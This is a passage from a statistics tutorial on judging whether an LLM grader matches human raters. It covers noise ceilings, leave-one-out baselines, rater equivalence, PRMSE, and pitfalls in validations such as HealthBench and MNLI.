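| Noise ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

BERT's results on ELLIPSE are a clear case of the inflation. It beat human–human agreement on five of the six traits, but on none of them did it reach the level expected of a model as noisy as one rater. The stronger model passed that level on all six traits, and its ASAP counterpart did so on five of eight prompts. (The comparison is loose, because the developers of these two models prepared the data somewhat differently.)

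Models trained on human scores can do better than one rater because minimising squared error against noisy scores pushes them towards the average score an essay would get. A model that learns from thousands of essays can therefore average out errors that a single rater could not. A language model that judges from written instructions alone has not been trained on the panel's scores. It may still be less noisy than a person, but the developer has to show that it is.

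### A check with 80 raters

The value √(r R_k) assumes that all raters are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, about 80 people rated the fluency of 140 speeches, which is enough to check the formula against real ratings. The reliability of their average implies a single-rater reliability of 0.37, close to the correlation of 0.39 between two raters. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the panel's average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

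The raters were not equally noisy, however. The median rater correlated with the average at 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, so a minority of poor raters must have pulled the mean down. The prediction still holds because two raters with independent errors correlate at the product of their individual correlations with the true scores. The average correlation over all pairs is therefore close to the square of the average individual correlation, and 0.62 squared is 0.39. But a judge that scored 0.68 would be above the mean for raters and still score lower than most of them.

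The study's own scorer combines measurements of pauses and speech rate with a language model's fluency score. Its scores correlated with the panel's average at 0.82 on the 130 learners' speeches it could score. That would look like twice the human level if compared with 0.39. The right comparison is with how well individual raters agreed with the consensus. The scorer's lead is smaller by that measure but still real, since it agreed with the consensus better than 81% of the raters did.

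The ratings from SummEval's five crowdworkers provide a second check. Their single-rater reliability of about 0.49 implies a correlation of 0.62 between one crowdworker and the average of the other four, and Narayanan measured 0.62. The match is less close for the three experts, whose predicted correlation was 0.72 and measured correlation was 0.76.

### Two validations that mix the comparisons

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used GPT-5 as a judge to score work that 162 people had produced with a chatbot's help. To validate the judge, three people rated 54 submissions for each of three tasks. The paper reports the judge's correlation with the average of the three people's ratings alongside the average correlation between two raters. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas.

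| Task | Two raters | Judge and average of three | Judge as noisy as one rater | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Outreach message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Humorous acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

The paper concludes from the equal averages that the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another. It also calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer, though its own judge exceeded that ceiling on image generation. A judge as noisy as one rater should have averaged about 0.41. This judge averaged only 0.30, though with so few submissions the difference could be due to chance.

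The figures support using the judge on images, where it did at least roughly as well as one person would have. On the other two tasks, outreach messages and acronyms, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that people produced better work with more capable models, because the judge's scores differed significantly between models on those two tasks but not on images. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide such a difference, but a bias toward the newer models' style could create one, and the validation is too weak to rule that out.

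The raters in the second case were much more careful. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find formulas that describe scientific data. Judges decided whether each formula was scientifically valid, how much of a hidden formula's structure it had recovered, and whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. Five experts made the same decisions, and Huang and colleagues compared each judge with the experts' majority label. The kappas were 0.82 for validity, 0.84 for structure and 0.77 for memorisation, compared with averages of 0.87, 0.84 and 0.76 between pairs of experts. The paper reports that the judges fall within the human range.

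A majority vote of five removes noise much as an average does. For a judge as good as one expert, the formula gives agreement with the majority of about 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85, although it is only approximate for kappas and majority votes. The validity judge was probably worse than one expert. It differed from the majority on 8% of 892 checks. A kappa of 0.87 implies that two experts disagreed on about 6%, so each would have differed from the shared answer on only about 3% if their errors were independent.

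Still, the inflation is small when experts agree this well. Huang and colleagues also report the matched comparison, in which individual experts agreed with the judges at kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 across the three decisions, and with one another at 0.62 to 0.91. These ranges support their claim that the judges are broadly comparable to experts, but because they combine the three decisions, they cannot show whether the judges are weaker on one of them.

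### Dividing by the noise ceiling

A developer may want to know how well the judge tracks the true scores, regardless of panel size. The judge's correlation with the pooled label equals its correlation with the true scores multiplied by √R_k, so dividing by √R_k gives the correlation with the true scores. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation.

In the running example, correcting for noise in the averaged human ratings raises the judge's correlation from 0.55 to 0.63. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, so one person's ratings correlate with the true scores at the square root of 0.40, which is also 0.63. This is the human figure to compare with the judge's corrected score. Comparing the corrected 0.63 with the uncorrected 0.40 would exaggerate the judge's performance even more than comparing 0.55 with 0.40.

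Parkinson and colleagues show how to estimate the ceiling from the ratings alone. They randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The mean correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, so the ceiling is √0.525, or 0.737. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.262 by 0.737 gives a corrected correlation of 0.355. They estimate that the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per photograph and 0.87 with twenty.

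The ceiling also helped them interpret a disappointing result. A second version of their system scored 44% higher on a standard benchmark but correlated with the field ratings at 0.250, no better than the first. Noisy ratings cannot be the main reason both versions did so badly, because the ceiling allowed correlations up to 0.737. Parkinson and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the 49 training images came from another country and a different kind of camera. They advise researchers to publish the uncorrected correlation and the ceiling along with any corrected figure, because the correction makes the headline result look better.

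Another way to remove the effect of panel size is to estimate how many human raters a judge is equivalent to. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the participants' average rating about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants did, which the paper calls a "rater equivalence" of two. By the same reasoning, the speaking-test scorer would be equivalent to three or four average raters. A rater equivalence is easier to understand than a corrected correlation, but it depends just as much on how noisy the raters are, and a judge of fixed quality has a higher one when the raters are careless.

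### Uneven noise

Spearman–Brown assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. Often neither is true: some replies attract three ratings and others thirty, and raters may agree on a plainly bad reply but not on a mediocre one. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, handles this by estimating the noise in each item's average separately:

ρ-Perfect = √[(Var(Y) − mean(s_i²/m_i)) / Var(Y)]

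Here Var(Y) is the variance of the average ratings across items, s_i² is the variance of item i's ratings, and m_i is the number of ratings for item i. In the running example, where every reply has five ratings, the formula gives √[(0.52 − 0.12)/0.52], or 0.88 as before. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

If ρ-Perfect is right, its square should equal the correlation between the averages of two similar panels. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in existing datasets into two halves and using one half to predict its correlation with the other. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73 for film ratings and both 0.80 for one set of speech clips. For another set of speech clips, the prediction was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

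Two common alternatives to correlating separate halves of the ratings did worse. On the film ratings, which had 5 to 583 ratings per film, an intraclass correlation gave a reliability of 0.90, while the two halves correlated at 0.73. Another method correlates the average of a random half of the raters with the average of the full pool, so some ratings are counted in both averages. On the second set of speech clips, it gave 0.72, while two separate halves correlated at 0.30. A model that correlated with the ratings at 0.50 would have a corrected correlation of 0.59 if the reliability were taken as 0.72, and 0.92 if it were taken as 0.30.

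Cumlin also uses the ceiling to find where a model is weak. One model's predictions of speech quality correlated with human ratings at 0.87 overall, 0.62 on clean recordings and 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceilings were 0.95, 0.82 and 0.70. Noise in the ratings explains part of the drop on distorted recordings, but dividing each correlation by its ceiling still gives only 0.56 for those recordings, against 0.92 overall.

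### Errors in the size of scores

Correlations, corrected or not, ignore whether the judge's scores are too high or too spread out. Educational testing has a correction that does not, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It compares the judge's squared error against the true scores with the error from giving every item the same average score:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(J − T)²] / Var(T)

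Nobody observes T, but if the judge's errors are independent of the panel's, its mean squared error against the pooled label (MSE_Y) is too large by exactly Var(E)/k. The variance of the pooled label exceeds Var(T) by the same amount. Subtracting it from both gives

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE_Y − Var(E)/k) / (Var(Y) − Var(E)/k)

A perfect judge has a PRMSE of 1 whatever the size of the panel. In the running example, a judge as noisy as one person and correct on average has a squared error of 0.72 against the pooled label, or 0.60 after the correction. Its PRMSE is 1 − 0.60/0.40, or −0.5, which means that giving every reply the average score would produce smaller errors than using this judge's scores or any one person's. If the developer moves each of the judge's scores 60% of the way towards the average, PRMSE rises to 0.40, although the ranking of the replies and the correlation stay the same.

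The reason is that averaging reduces the spread of the human scores as well as their noise. One person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in the example, and the five-person average has one of 0.72. A judge that uses the scale the way a person does will therefore give more extreme scores than the pooled label. Correlation is unaffected, but weighted kappa and alpha fall. For weighted kappa, Uto uses the approximation

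κ ≈ corr(J, Y) × 2σ_J σ_Y / (σ_J² + σ_Y² + (μ_J − μ_Y)²)

where σ and μ are the standard deviations and means of the two sets of scores. A judge as noisy as one person gets a weighted kappa, and an interval alpha, of 0.53 where its correlation is 0.55. That is still well above the human–human figure of 0.40, so switching from correlation to alpha does not remove the inflation. The loss is larger when raters are noisier: with ten raters who correlate at 0.20, the judge's correlation is 0.38 and its weighted kappa 0.31.

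A constant offset lowers agreement more. If the judge also scores half a point too high, its weighted kappa drops to 0.45 and its alpha to 0.41, almost the same as the agreement between two people. A developer could easily conclude that the judge is as good as a human rater, when it has human-level noise plus a constant upward bias. Conversely, compressing a judge's scores to match the spread of the pooled label can raise its alpha without making it any better at telling good replies from bad.

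### When the corrections fail

All these corrections depend on a good estimate of the panel's noise. With five raters and 50 replies, an estimated single-rater reliability of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the real value could well be 0.30 or 0.50. Between those values, the noise ceiling rises only from 0.83 to 0.91, but the score expected of a judge as noisy as one person rises from 0.45 to 0.65. A judge that scored 0.55 could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than one person. A developer who reports only the ceiling will miss most of this uncertainty.

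Correlated errors are harder to handle because adding items does not help. Suppose that 0.10 of the apparent true-score variance of 0.40 comes from a mistake this particular panel shares, perhaps because one trainer taught all five raters the same wrong rule. Averaging cannot remove it. The raters still correlate at 0.40, and the developer still calculates a ceiling of 0.88, but a judge that matched the real true scores exactly would reach only √(0.30/0.52), or 0.76. After correction, its estimated correlation with the true scores would be 0.87 instead of 1. A judge that also reproduced the panel's mistake could reach 0.88 and appear perfect after correction. PRMSE would favour it for the same reason. Uto warns that shared biases can put the real ceiling below the calculated one.

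Averaging ratings removes much less error when the raters' errors are even modestly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Five human raters with the same error correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent raters.

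Splitting a panel in two cannot detect an error that both halves share. Their averages will correlate well, and the reliability estimate will count the shared error as true score. Cumlin's validation has this limitation. Cumlin reports that the covariance between the two halves' errors was below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset, but a number that small almost certainly reflects how it was calculated rather than how real raters behave.

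How good a judge's score looks can depend heavily on whether the human raters' errors are independent. In SummEval, the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 once they had seen one another's scores, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they made real corrections or simply moved towards their existing average. If they made real corrections, another expert of the same standard would be expected to correlate with the panel's average at about 0.79, and the 0.55 that Narayanan's judge scored is poor. If they simply moved towards their average, it was no more reliable than before, so a new expert working alone would have reached about 0.53 and the judge was as good as an expert.

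These corrections also cannot detect a panel that reliably rates the wrong thing. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers have almost the same average noise ceiling, about 0.91. Dividing by that ceiling raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.55 to 0.60 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.04.

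## Leave-one-out baselines

The formulas in the previous section predict how well one more person would agree with a pooled label, assuming that raters are equally noisy and make independent errors. A developer who knows which person gave each rating can measure this directly, by treating each member of the panel in turn as if that person were the judge:

1. Set one rater's scores aside.
2. Average the remaining raters' scores for each item.
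3. Correlate the held-out rater's scores with these averages, then correlate the judge's scores with the same averages.
4. Repeat for every rater, and average the human correlations and the judge's correlations separately.

In the running example, the held-out person and the judge are each compared with a pool of four people. The expected correlation for the held-out person is 0.54, and a judge as noisy as one person should get the same.

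The procedure copes with raters who differ in quality but, like those formulas, it cannot detect errors that the whole panel shares.

### A worked example

Four people and a judge rate five replies from 1 to 5.

| Reply | A | B | C | D | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

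With A held out, the pool is the average of B, C and D, which is 2, 2.33, 3, 3.67 and 4 for the five replies. Every column has a mean of 3, so A's deviations from the mean are −2, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the pool's are −1, −0.67, 0, 0.67 and 1. The products of these paired deviations add up to 3.67. The squared deviations add up to 6 for A and 2.89 for the pool, so A's correlation with the pool is 3.67/√(6 × 2.89), or 0.88. The same calculation for the judge gives 2.33/√(4 × 2.89), or 0.69.

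| Held out | Person's correlation | Judge's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| D | −0.37 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The judge has a higher average correlation than the people, 0.59 to 0.44. But D's scores tend to fall when everyone else's rise, which lowers the human average. If the developer drops D and repeats the procedure, the people average 0.74 and the judge 0.56, and the judge does worse than each remaining person. An average over raters can hide a careless one, so a developer should also publish the individual correlations.

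Dropping every rater who disagrees with the rest would be a mistake, because D might be the only pharmacist on the panel. It is safer to exclude raters using criteria that are fixed in advance and don't depend on their agreement with others. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a sentence changes what people associate with a word, excluded participants who failed an attention check, averaged less than seven seconds per item, or gave every item the same score.

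Individual correlations are also unreliable when each person rated only a few items. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute. Each participant gave 55 ratings, or about 18 per gender. A correlation of 0.5 over 18 items has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so some careful participants will look careless by chance.

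### Ways to get the baseline wrong

The most damaging mistake is to compare a rater with a pooled label that includes their own rating. In the running example, one-fifth of the label is then that person's own rating, error included, which raises the human correlation from 0.54 to √0.52, or 0.72. A judge as noisy as one person, which gets 0.55 against the same five-person average, would look far worse than a human. The inflation shrinks slowly as the panel grows. With 20 raters, the human correlation is still 0.66 when it should be 0.61.

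A milder mistake, which favours the judge, is to compare its correlation with the full panel to a human baseline that uses one rater fewer. Developers often do this because they already have the full-panel correlation. It gives the judge a small edge with five raters (0.55 to 0.54) and a larger one with three (0.52 to 0.48). Wan and colleagues scored models against the average of all raters and each person against the average of the other raters, but they had about 17 ratings per attribute for each gender, so the edge was negligible.

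Small panels cause problems even if the developer makes neither mistake. Holding out one of three raters leaves a pool of two, whose reliability in the running example is 0.57, compared with 0.40 for one person and 0.77 for the full panel of five. With yes/no labels, a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree, and dropping those items would remove many of the hard cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a fourth physician break ties between the remaining two.

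Some datasets make a true leave-one-out baseline impossible because their columns don't correspond to people. In SCRIBE, 921 participants each rated at most 14 of 969 items. To estimate reliability, Kolling and colleagues sorted the ratings into eight columns, each combining many participants. This works for estimating reliability, but holding out one of these columns would not show how well one person agrees with the others. If people differ in severity, a column that mixes severe and lenient raters is noisier than any one rater's scores. If a third of the error variance in the running example came from stable differences in severity, a mixed column would correlate at 0.54 with the average of four other mixed columns. A person who rated every item would reach 0.63 against the average of four others who did the same, because a constant offset doesn't affect a correlation. Using columns would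 therefore set the human baseline too low.

### Earlier uses

Researchers held out human answers long before they used language models as graders. Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE (2004) scores a summary by how many words or phrases it shares with human-written reference summaries. Lin wanted to compare machines with people, but the references were usually the only human summaries available. Lin therefore removed each of the M references in turn and scored it against the other M − 1, a procedure he called jackknifing. He also scored machine summaries against each set of M − 1 references and averaged the results. Humans and machines had to be scored against the same number of references because ROUGE uses the best match, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it.

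SQuAD (Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2016), a reading comprehension test, used a simpler version. Each evaluation question had at least three human answers. The researchers treated one as the human's attempt and scored it against the others, which gave a human F1 score (a measure of word overlap) of 86.8%. Models could match any of the answers, including the one held out for the human, so they had an extra chance to score well. Claims that a model had passed human performance on SQuAD therefore relied on a human figure that was somewhat too low.

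Neuroscientists testing a model of brain activity often report two "noise ceilings", which Nili and colleagues (2014) popularised. The lower ceiling uses the correct procedure and is the average correlation between each participant's data and the mean of the other participants. The upper ceiling includes the participant in the mean. In the running example these would be 0.54 and 0.72. They bracket the highest average correlation that a model could have with *individual* participants, which is √0.40, or 0.63.

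A developer who uses these ceilings to interpret a correlation with a *pooled* label will misread it. A perfect judge would correlate with the five-person average at 0.88, well above the upper ceiling. Wan and colleagues describe the leave-one-out figure as both a ceiling and the level of a typical rater. Only the second description fits their comparison, and some of their models exceeded that figure.

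### Comparing the judge with one person at a time

A developer can also avoid pooling by comparing the judge's average correlation with individual raters to the average correlation between pairs of raters. With five raters, the first average covers five correlations and the second covers ten. In the running example, the average between raters is 0.40. A judge as noisy as one person would also get 0.40, and a perfect judge would get 0.63. For averages of graded scores, this comparison leads to the same conclusion as the leave-one-out baseline. A perfect judge's correlation is 1.58 times the human one by either method.

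With yes/no labels, a judge's lead over a single person can be much larger when both are scored against a majority vote than when both are scored against one randomly chosen person. Suppose 60% of people would call any given reply in a set helpful, and a judge calls every reply helpful. The judge matches the majority vote of a very large panel every time, and a single person matches it 60% of the time, so the judge leads by 40 points. The judge agrees with one randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and two people agree with each other 52% of the time, so the judge leads by 8 points.

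In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring against one rater at a time when raters' disagreements are legitimate differences of opinion. The average score then estimates how often a user would agree with the judge. A majority vote overstates that agreement because it discards minority opinions. When an item has a correct answer that nobody can check, Resnick and colleagues find that no panel size is reliably best. A larger panel can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

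### How many raters a judge is worth

Resnick and colleagues also developed rater equivalence, first called survey equivalence. To calculate it, the developer splits each item's ratings into an evaluation group, usually one rater, and a benchmark group, then scores both the benchmark group's combined label and the judge against the evaluation group. Repeating this with benchmark groups of different sizes gives a "power curve", and the judge's rater equivalence is the benchmark group size at which the curve reaches the judge's score. In one example it is 1.96, equivalent to using two raters for 96% of the items and one rater for the rest.

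The result depends on how the developer combines the benchmark labels. If two raters vote on a yes/no question and a coin flip breaks ties, their vote is no better than one rater's. The power curve is then flat between one and two raters, so a judge only slightly better than one rater would seem to be worth more than two raters. Resnick and colleagues recommend a combiner that uses patterns in the whole dataset to estimate how likely the next rater is to say yes.

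The curve is also shorter for small panels. With five raters and one reserved for evaluation, it ends at four, so the developer can say only that a very good judge is equivalent to at least four raters.

SCRIBE is a large, recent example with graded scores. Kolling and colleagues had participants rate how strongly a property such as "motion" applied to a word such as "bus", shown either on its own or in a sentence meant to weaken or strengthen the association. SCRIBE's score is the average of four language models' ratings. They compared both this score and the mean of one to four raters with the mean of four other raters.

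| Correlation with the mean of four other raters | Word alone | Weakening sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Two raters | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Three raters | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Four raters | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| SCRIBE | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

For words alone, the single-rater reliability was 0.40, as in the running example, and the measured correlation for one rater matches the expected 0.54.

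Using the Spearman–Brown formula and an eight-person average, Kolling and colleagues estimate that SCRIBE was equivalent to 2.6 human raters for words alone, 5.1 with a weakening sentence and 4.1 with a strengthening one. After correction for noise, however, its correlation was almost the same for words alone (0.80) as with a weakening sentence (0.81). Noisier human ratings raise a judge's rater equivalence, and the ratings were noisier when people had to consider a sentence, with a single-rater reliability of 0.27.

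### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models answer health questions, and its validation compares the judge, GPT-4.1, with individual physicians. GPT-4.1 receives an answer and a list of criteria that physicians wrote, and marks each criterion as met or not met. OpenAI also had physicians make these decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs an answer with one of 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Most cases have two physicians' grades, and none has more than five.

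HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1. For the label "met", F1 is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of cases that both graders mark as met and d is the number on which they differ. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a judge that always gives the more common label scores badly. OpenAI's code compares the judge with each physician's label, and each physician with the other physicians who graded the same case, so neither the judge nor the physicians are scored against a less noisy target.

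GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that adapts open models to medicine, ran the full test with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672. Both models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other.

Agreement between physicians is a low bar. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which implies an F1 of about 0.85 for "met" and only 0.51 for "not met". When one physician found that an answer failed a criterion, another agreed only about half the time. Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most atypical physicians and the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few careless physicians do not explain the disagreement.

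The validation also covers only a small part of what the judge does. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the criteria it applied were each specific to a single conversation. OpenAI did not test the judge on any of these criteria.

Results from *MeditronFO* suggest that this gap matters. OpenAI reports that its gpt-oss-120b model scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 90.6% on the consensus criteria, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Gemma as the judge, the same model scored 59.9% and 84.2%. Gemma was stricter on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the others, even though the two judges had agreed with physicians almost equally well. A developer could not have used the validation results to predict the seven-point difference in the overall score.

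### Later medical benchmarks

Several medical benchmarks have since adopted HealthBench's measure, but with different human baselines. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses the agreement between two physicians on 50 cases, which is a fair baseline if the judge is also scored on its agreement with one physician at a time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) allows a group of experts to replace the single physician. This sets a higher standard because a group's decision is usually less noisy.

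In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians graded 911 items and agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.756. The paper uses this figure as the reference line for candidate judges, but it compares the judges with adjudicated labels, which are less noisy than one physician's, so the reference line is too low.

The physicians' own agreement with the adjudicated labels, 0.858 and 0.898, is not a fair baseline either, because their grades helped determine those labels. The physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of the labels. If the adjudicator kept all of those and sided with one physician on each of the rest, their average agreement with the adjudicated labels must be 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%, even if the adjudicator chose between them at random. The two reported figures average exactly 87.8%.

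A new physician, whose grades were not used in the adjudicated labels, would score between these baselines. If the two physicians and the adjudicator are equally accurate and make independent errors, the new physician's expected agreement with the labels is about 82%. A judge with 78% agreement would score above the paper's reference line but below the new physician.

### Uncertainty

A fair leave-one-out comparison can still be too imprecise to support a conclusion. The usual way to measure the uncertainty is to draw many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculate the result for each. Developers can make mistakes in what they resample and in how they compare the judge with people.

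Ratings often come in clusters. HealthBench's 29,511 cases come from 3,671 conversations, about eight per conversation, and a confusing conversation can cause disagreement on all eight. *MeditronFO* therefore resampled whole conversations, and *JHealthBench-L* resampled whole cases. If the results within a conversation were correlated at 0.10, treating the eight cases as independent would make the confidence interval about 23% too narrow.

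The developer should also calculate the difference between judge and human within each resample. *MeditronFO* reports a second validation, in which 200 clinicians compared pairs of medical answers. On 1,325 pairs, a clinician agreed with the most common verdict of the other clinicians at a kappa of 0.309 (95% interval 0.267 to 0.350), and Gemma agreed with that verdict at 0.361 (0.322 to 0.400). The two intervals overlap. Two individual clinicians agreed at only 0.223, so using that figure as the baseline would have more than doubled Gemma's lead.

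Overlapping intervals do not show that the difference is due to chance. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.052 would be about −0.005 to 0.109. But a sample with many difficult pairs lowers both scores, so the estimates probably rise and fall together. If their correlation across resamples were 0.5, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.09, and Gemma's lead would be clear. The paired calculation is needed to determine which interval is right.

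Resampling only the items measures uncertainty for these particular raters. A claim that the judge is as good as people in general must also allow for the choice of raters. In the worked example, dropping one of the four people moved the human average from 0.44 to 0.74. The developer can resample raters as well as items, but drawing five raters from five with replacement selects someone more than once 96% of the time. If the developer holds out one copy of a rater and leaves another in the pool, that rater is compared partly with their own ratings, which raises the human baseline, so the developer must hold out every copy at once. Even then, five people are too few to support a precise claim about a population, however many items they rate.

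This imprecision can help a judge pass, depending on the acceptance rule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* tested its judge on 159 answers that three senior physicians had graded. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their mean. With three physicians, the lower quartile usually lies halfway between the lowest and middle scores, so a judge could pass while doing worse than two of the three. The interval condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and require the interval for the judge–human difference to rule out a larger one. The alternative annotator test makes a formal decision of this kind, and it also holds out one rater at a time.

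## Items on which human raters disagree

An overall agreement figure mixes items on which all raters agreed with items on which they split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, separated the two. Their main test used MNLI, a set of about 10,000 pairs of short texts. For each pair, five people had decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the automated grader and took its most common answer over 20 runs as its label for each pair.

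| How the five raters split | Share of items | Alpha among raters | Alpha, judge and majority | Raters who match the majority | Judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |
| 5–0 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| 3–2 or 3–1–1 | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

Measured by alpha, the judge matched the raters overall, did worse than they did on unanimous items, and seemed to do much better on the most contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy items create the illusion that judges approximate the human majority. They argue that a judge that really did so would not fall short on items where people agree perfectly.

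The same pattern appeared in other datasets. On SummEval, Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median score for coherence, close to the experts' 0.55 with one another. On unanimous summaries, Mistral's alpha was 0.35 and the experts' was 1.00. On summaries that got three different scores, Mistral's was 0.55 and the experts' was 0.19. Mistral's alpha was probably lower on the unanimous summaries because it hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts gave 5s often and agreed more at the ends of the scale. Its rank correlation with the experts, which such habits don't affect, was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries than on the contested ones (0.62 against 0.57).

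### Why the human figures say little about the raters

The alphas among MNLI's raters follow almost entirely from the way the items were grouped. Five people form ten pairs. If they split 4–1, six pairs agree, and correcting for chance agreement of one-third gives (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. If they split 3–2, four pairs agree and the corrected figure is 0.10. Any five people would get these values on items sorted this way, however carefully they worked.

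The alphas also have the earlier mismatch between agreement with individuals and agreement with a pooled label. The last two columns of the table compare both the judge and the raters with the majority, and the judge's large lead on the most contested items shrinks to one percentage point. That comparison is biased towards the raters, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

A leave-one-out baseline does not solve the problem. On an item with a 3–2 split, holding out a majority rater leaves a 2–2 tie, and holding out a minority rater leaves a 3–1 majority against that rater. The held-out rater can never agree with a clear majority of the others. If a coin flip breaks the ties, held-out raters match the rest 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels.

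### The random labeller

Elangovan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulation in which two people answer yes or no to a set of items and a third labeller answers at random. The random labels do badly when the two people agree on most items, but when they disagree on most items, the random labels seem to agree with the human labels better than the two people agree with each other. This happens because when two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, any third answer must match one of them.

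If yes and no are equally common and the two people disagree on a share d of the items, their alpha is about 1 − 2d. The random labeller's alpha is about zero whatever d is, so it is higher than theirs only when they disagree on more than half of the items, which means they agree less often than they would by chance.

Few whole datasets are that bad, but a group of items selected for disagreement can be that bad. On SummEval's most contested summaries, the experts' alpha for relevance was −0.09, so random scores would have done better. Random labels cannot explain the MNLI result, however, because they would have scored about zero and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.37. Its labels must have carried information about which answer most people chose.

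### The selection effect

A judge can produce the whole pattern even when it is as accurate as a human rater. Suppose a yes/no question is equally hard for every reply, and rater A, rater B and the judge each answer correctly 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another.

| | All replies | A and B agree (68%) | A and B disagree (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A agrees with B | 68% | 100% | 0% |
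| Judge agrees with A or B, on average | 68% | 76.5% | 50% |
| A or B is right, on average | 80% | 94.1% | 50% |
| Judge is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Sorting the replies by whether A and B agree makes the judge look much worse than a person on the "clear" replies and much better on the "contested" ones. The two groups differ only in the errors A and B made by chance. On each clear reply, they made either no error or the same error, and on each contested reply, exactly one of them made an error. The judge's errors played no part in the sorting, so its accuracy is 80% in both groups.

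When raters A and B disagree on a reply, the automated judge is more likely to be right than either of them. Any new human rater would have the same advantage, which is why it makes sense to ask a third person to break a tie. The judge's lead on these replies is therefore a poor reason to think it is better than people.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of error circular analysis. In their example, researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. That result can appear in pure noise, because neurons that were unusually quiet by chance will tend to be less quiet the next time. They recommend forming the groups with one part of the data and testing them on another.

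Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 MNLI items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. These are probably much the same items as the most contested group above. The new raters' most common label matched the original majority only 68% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet matched it 61% of the time.

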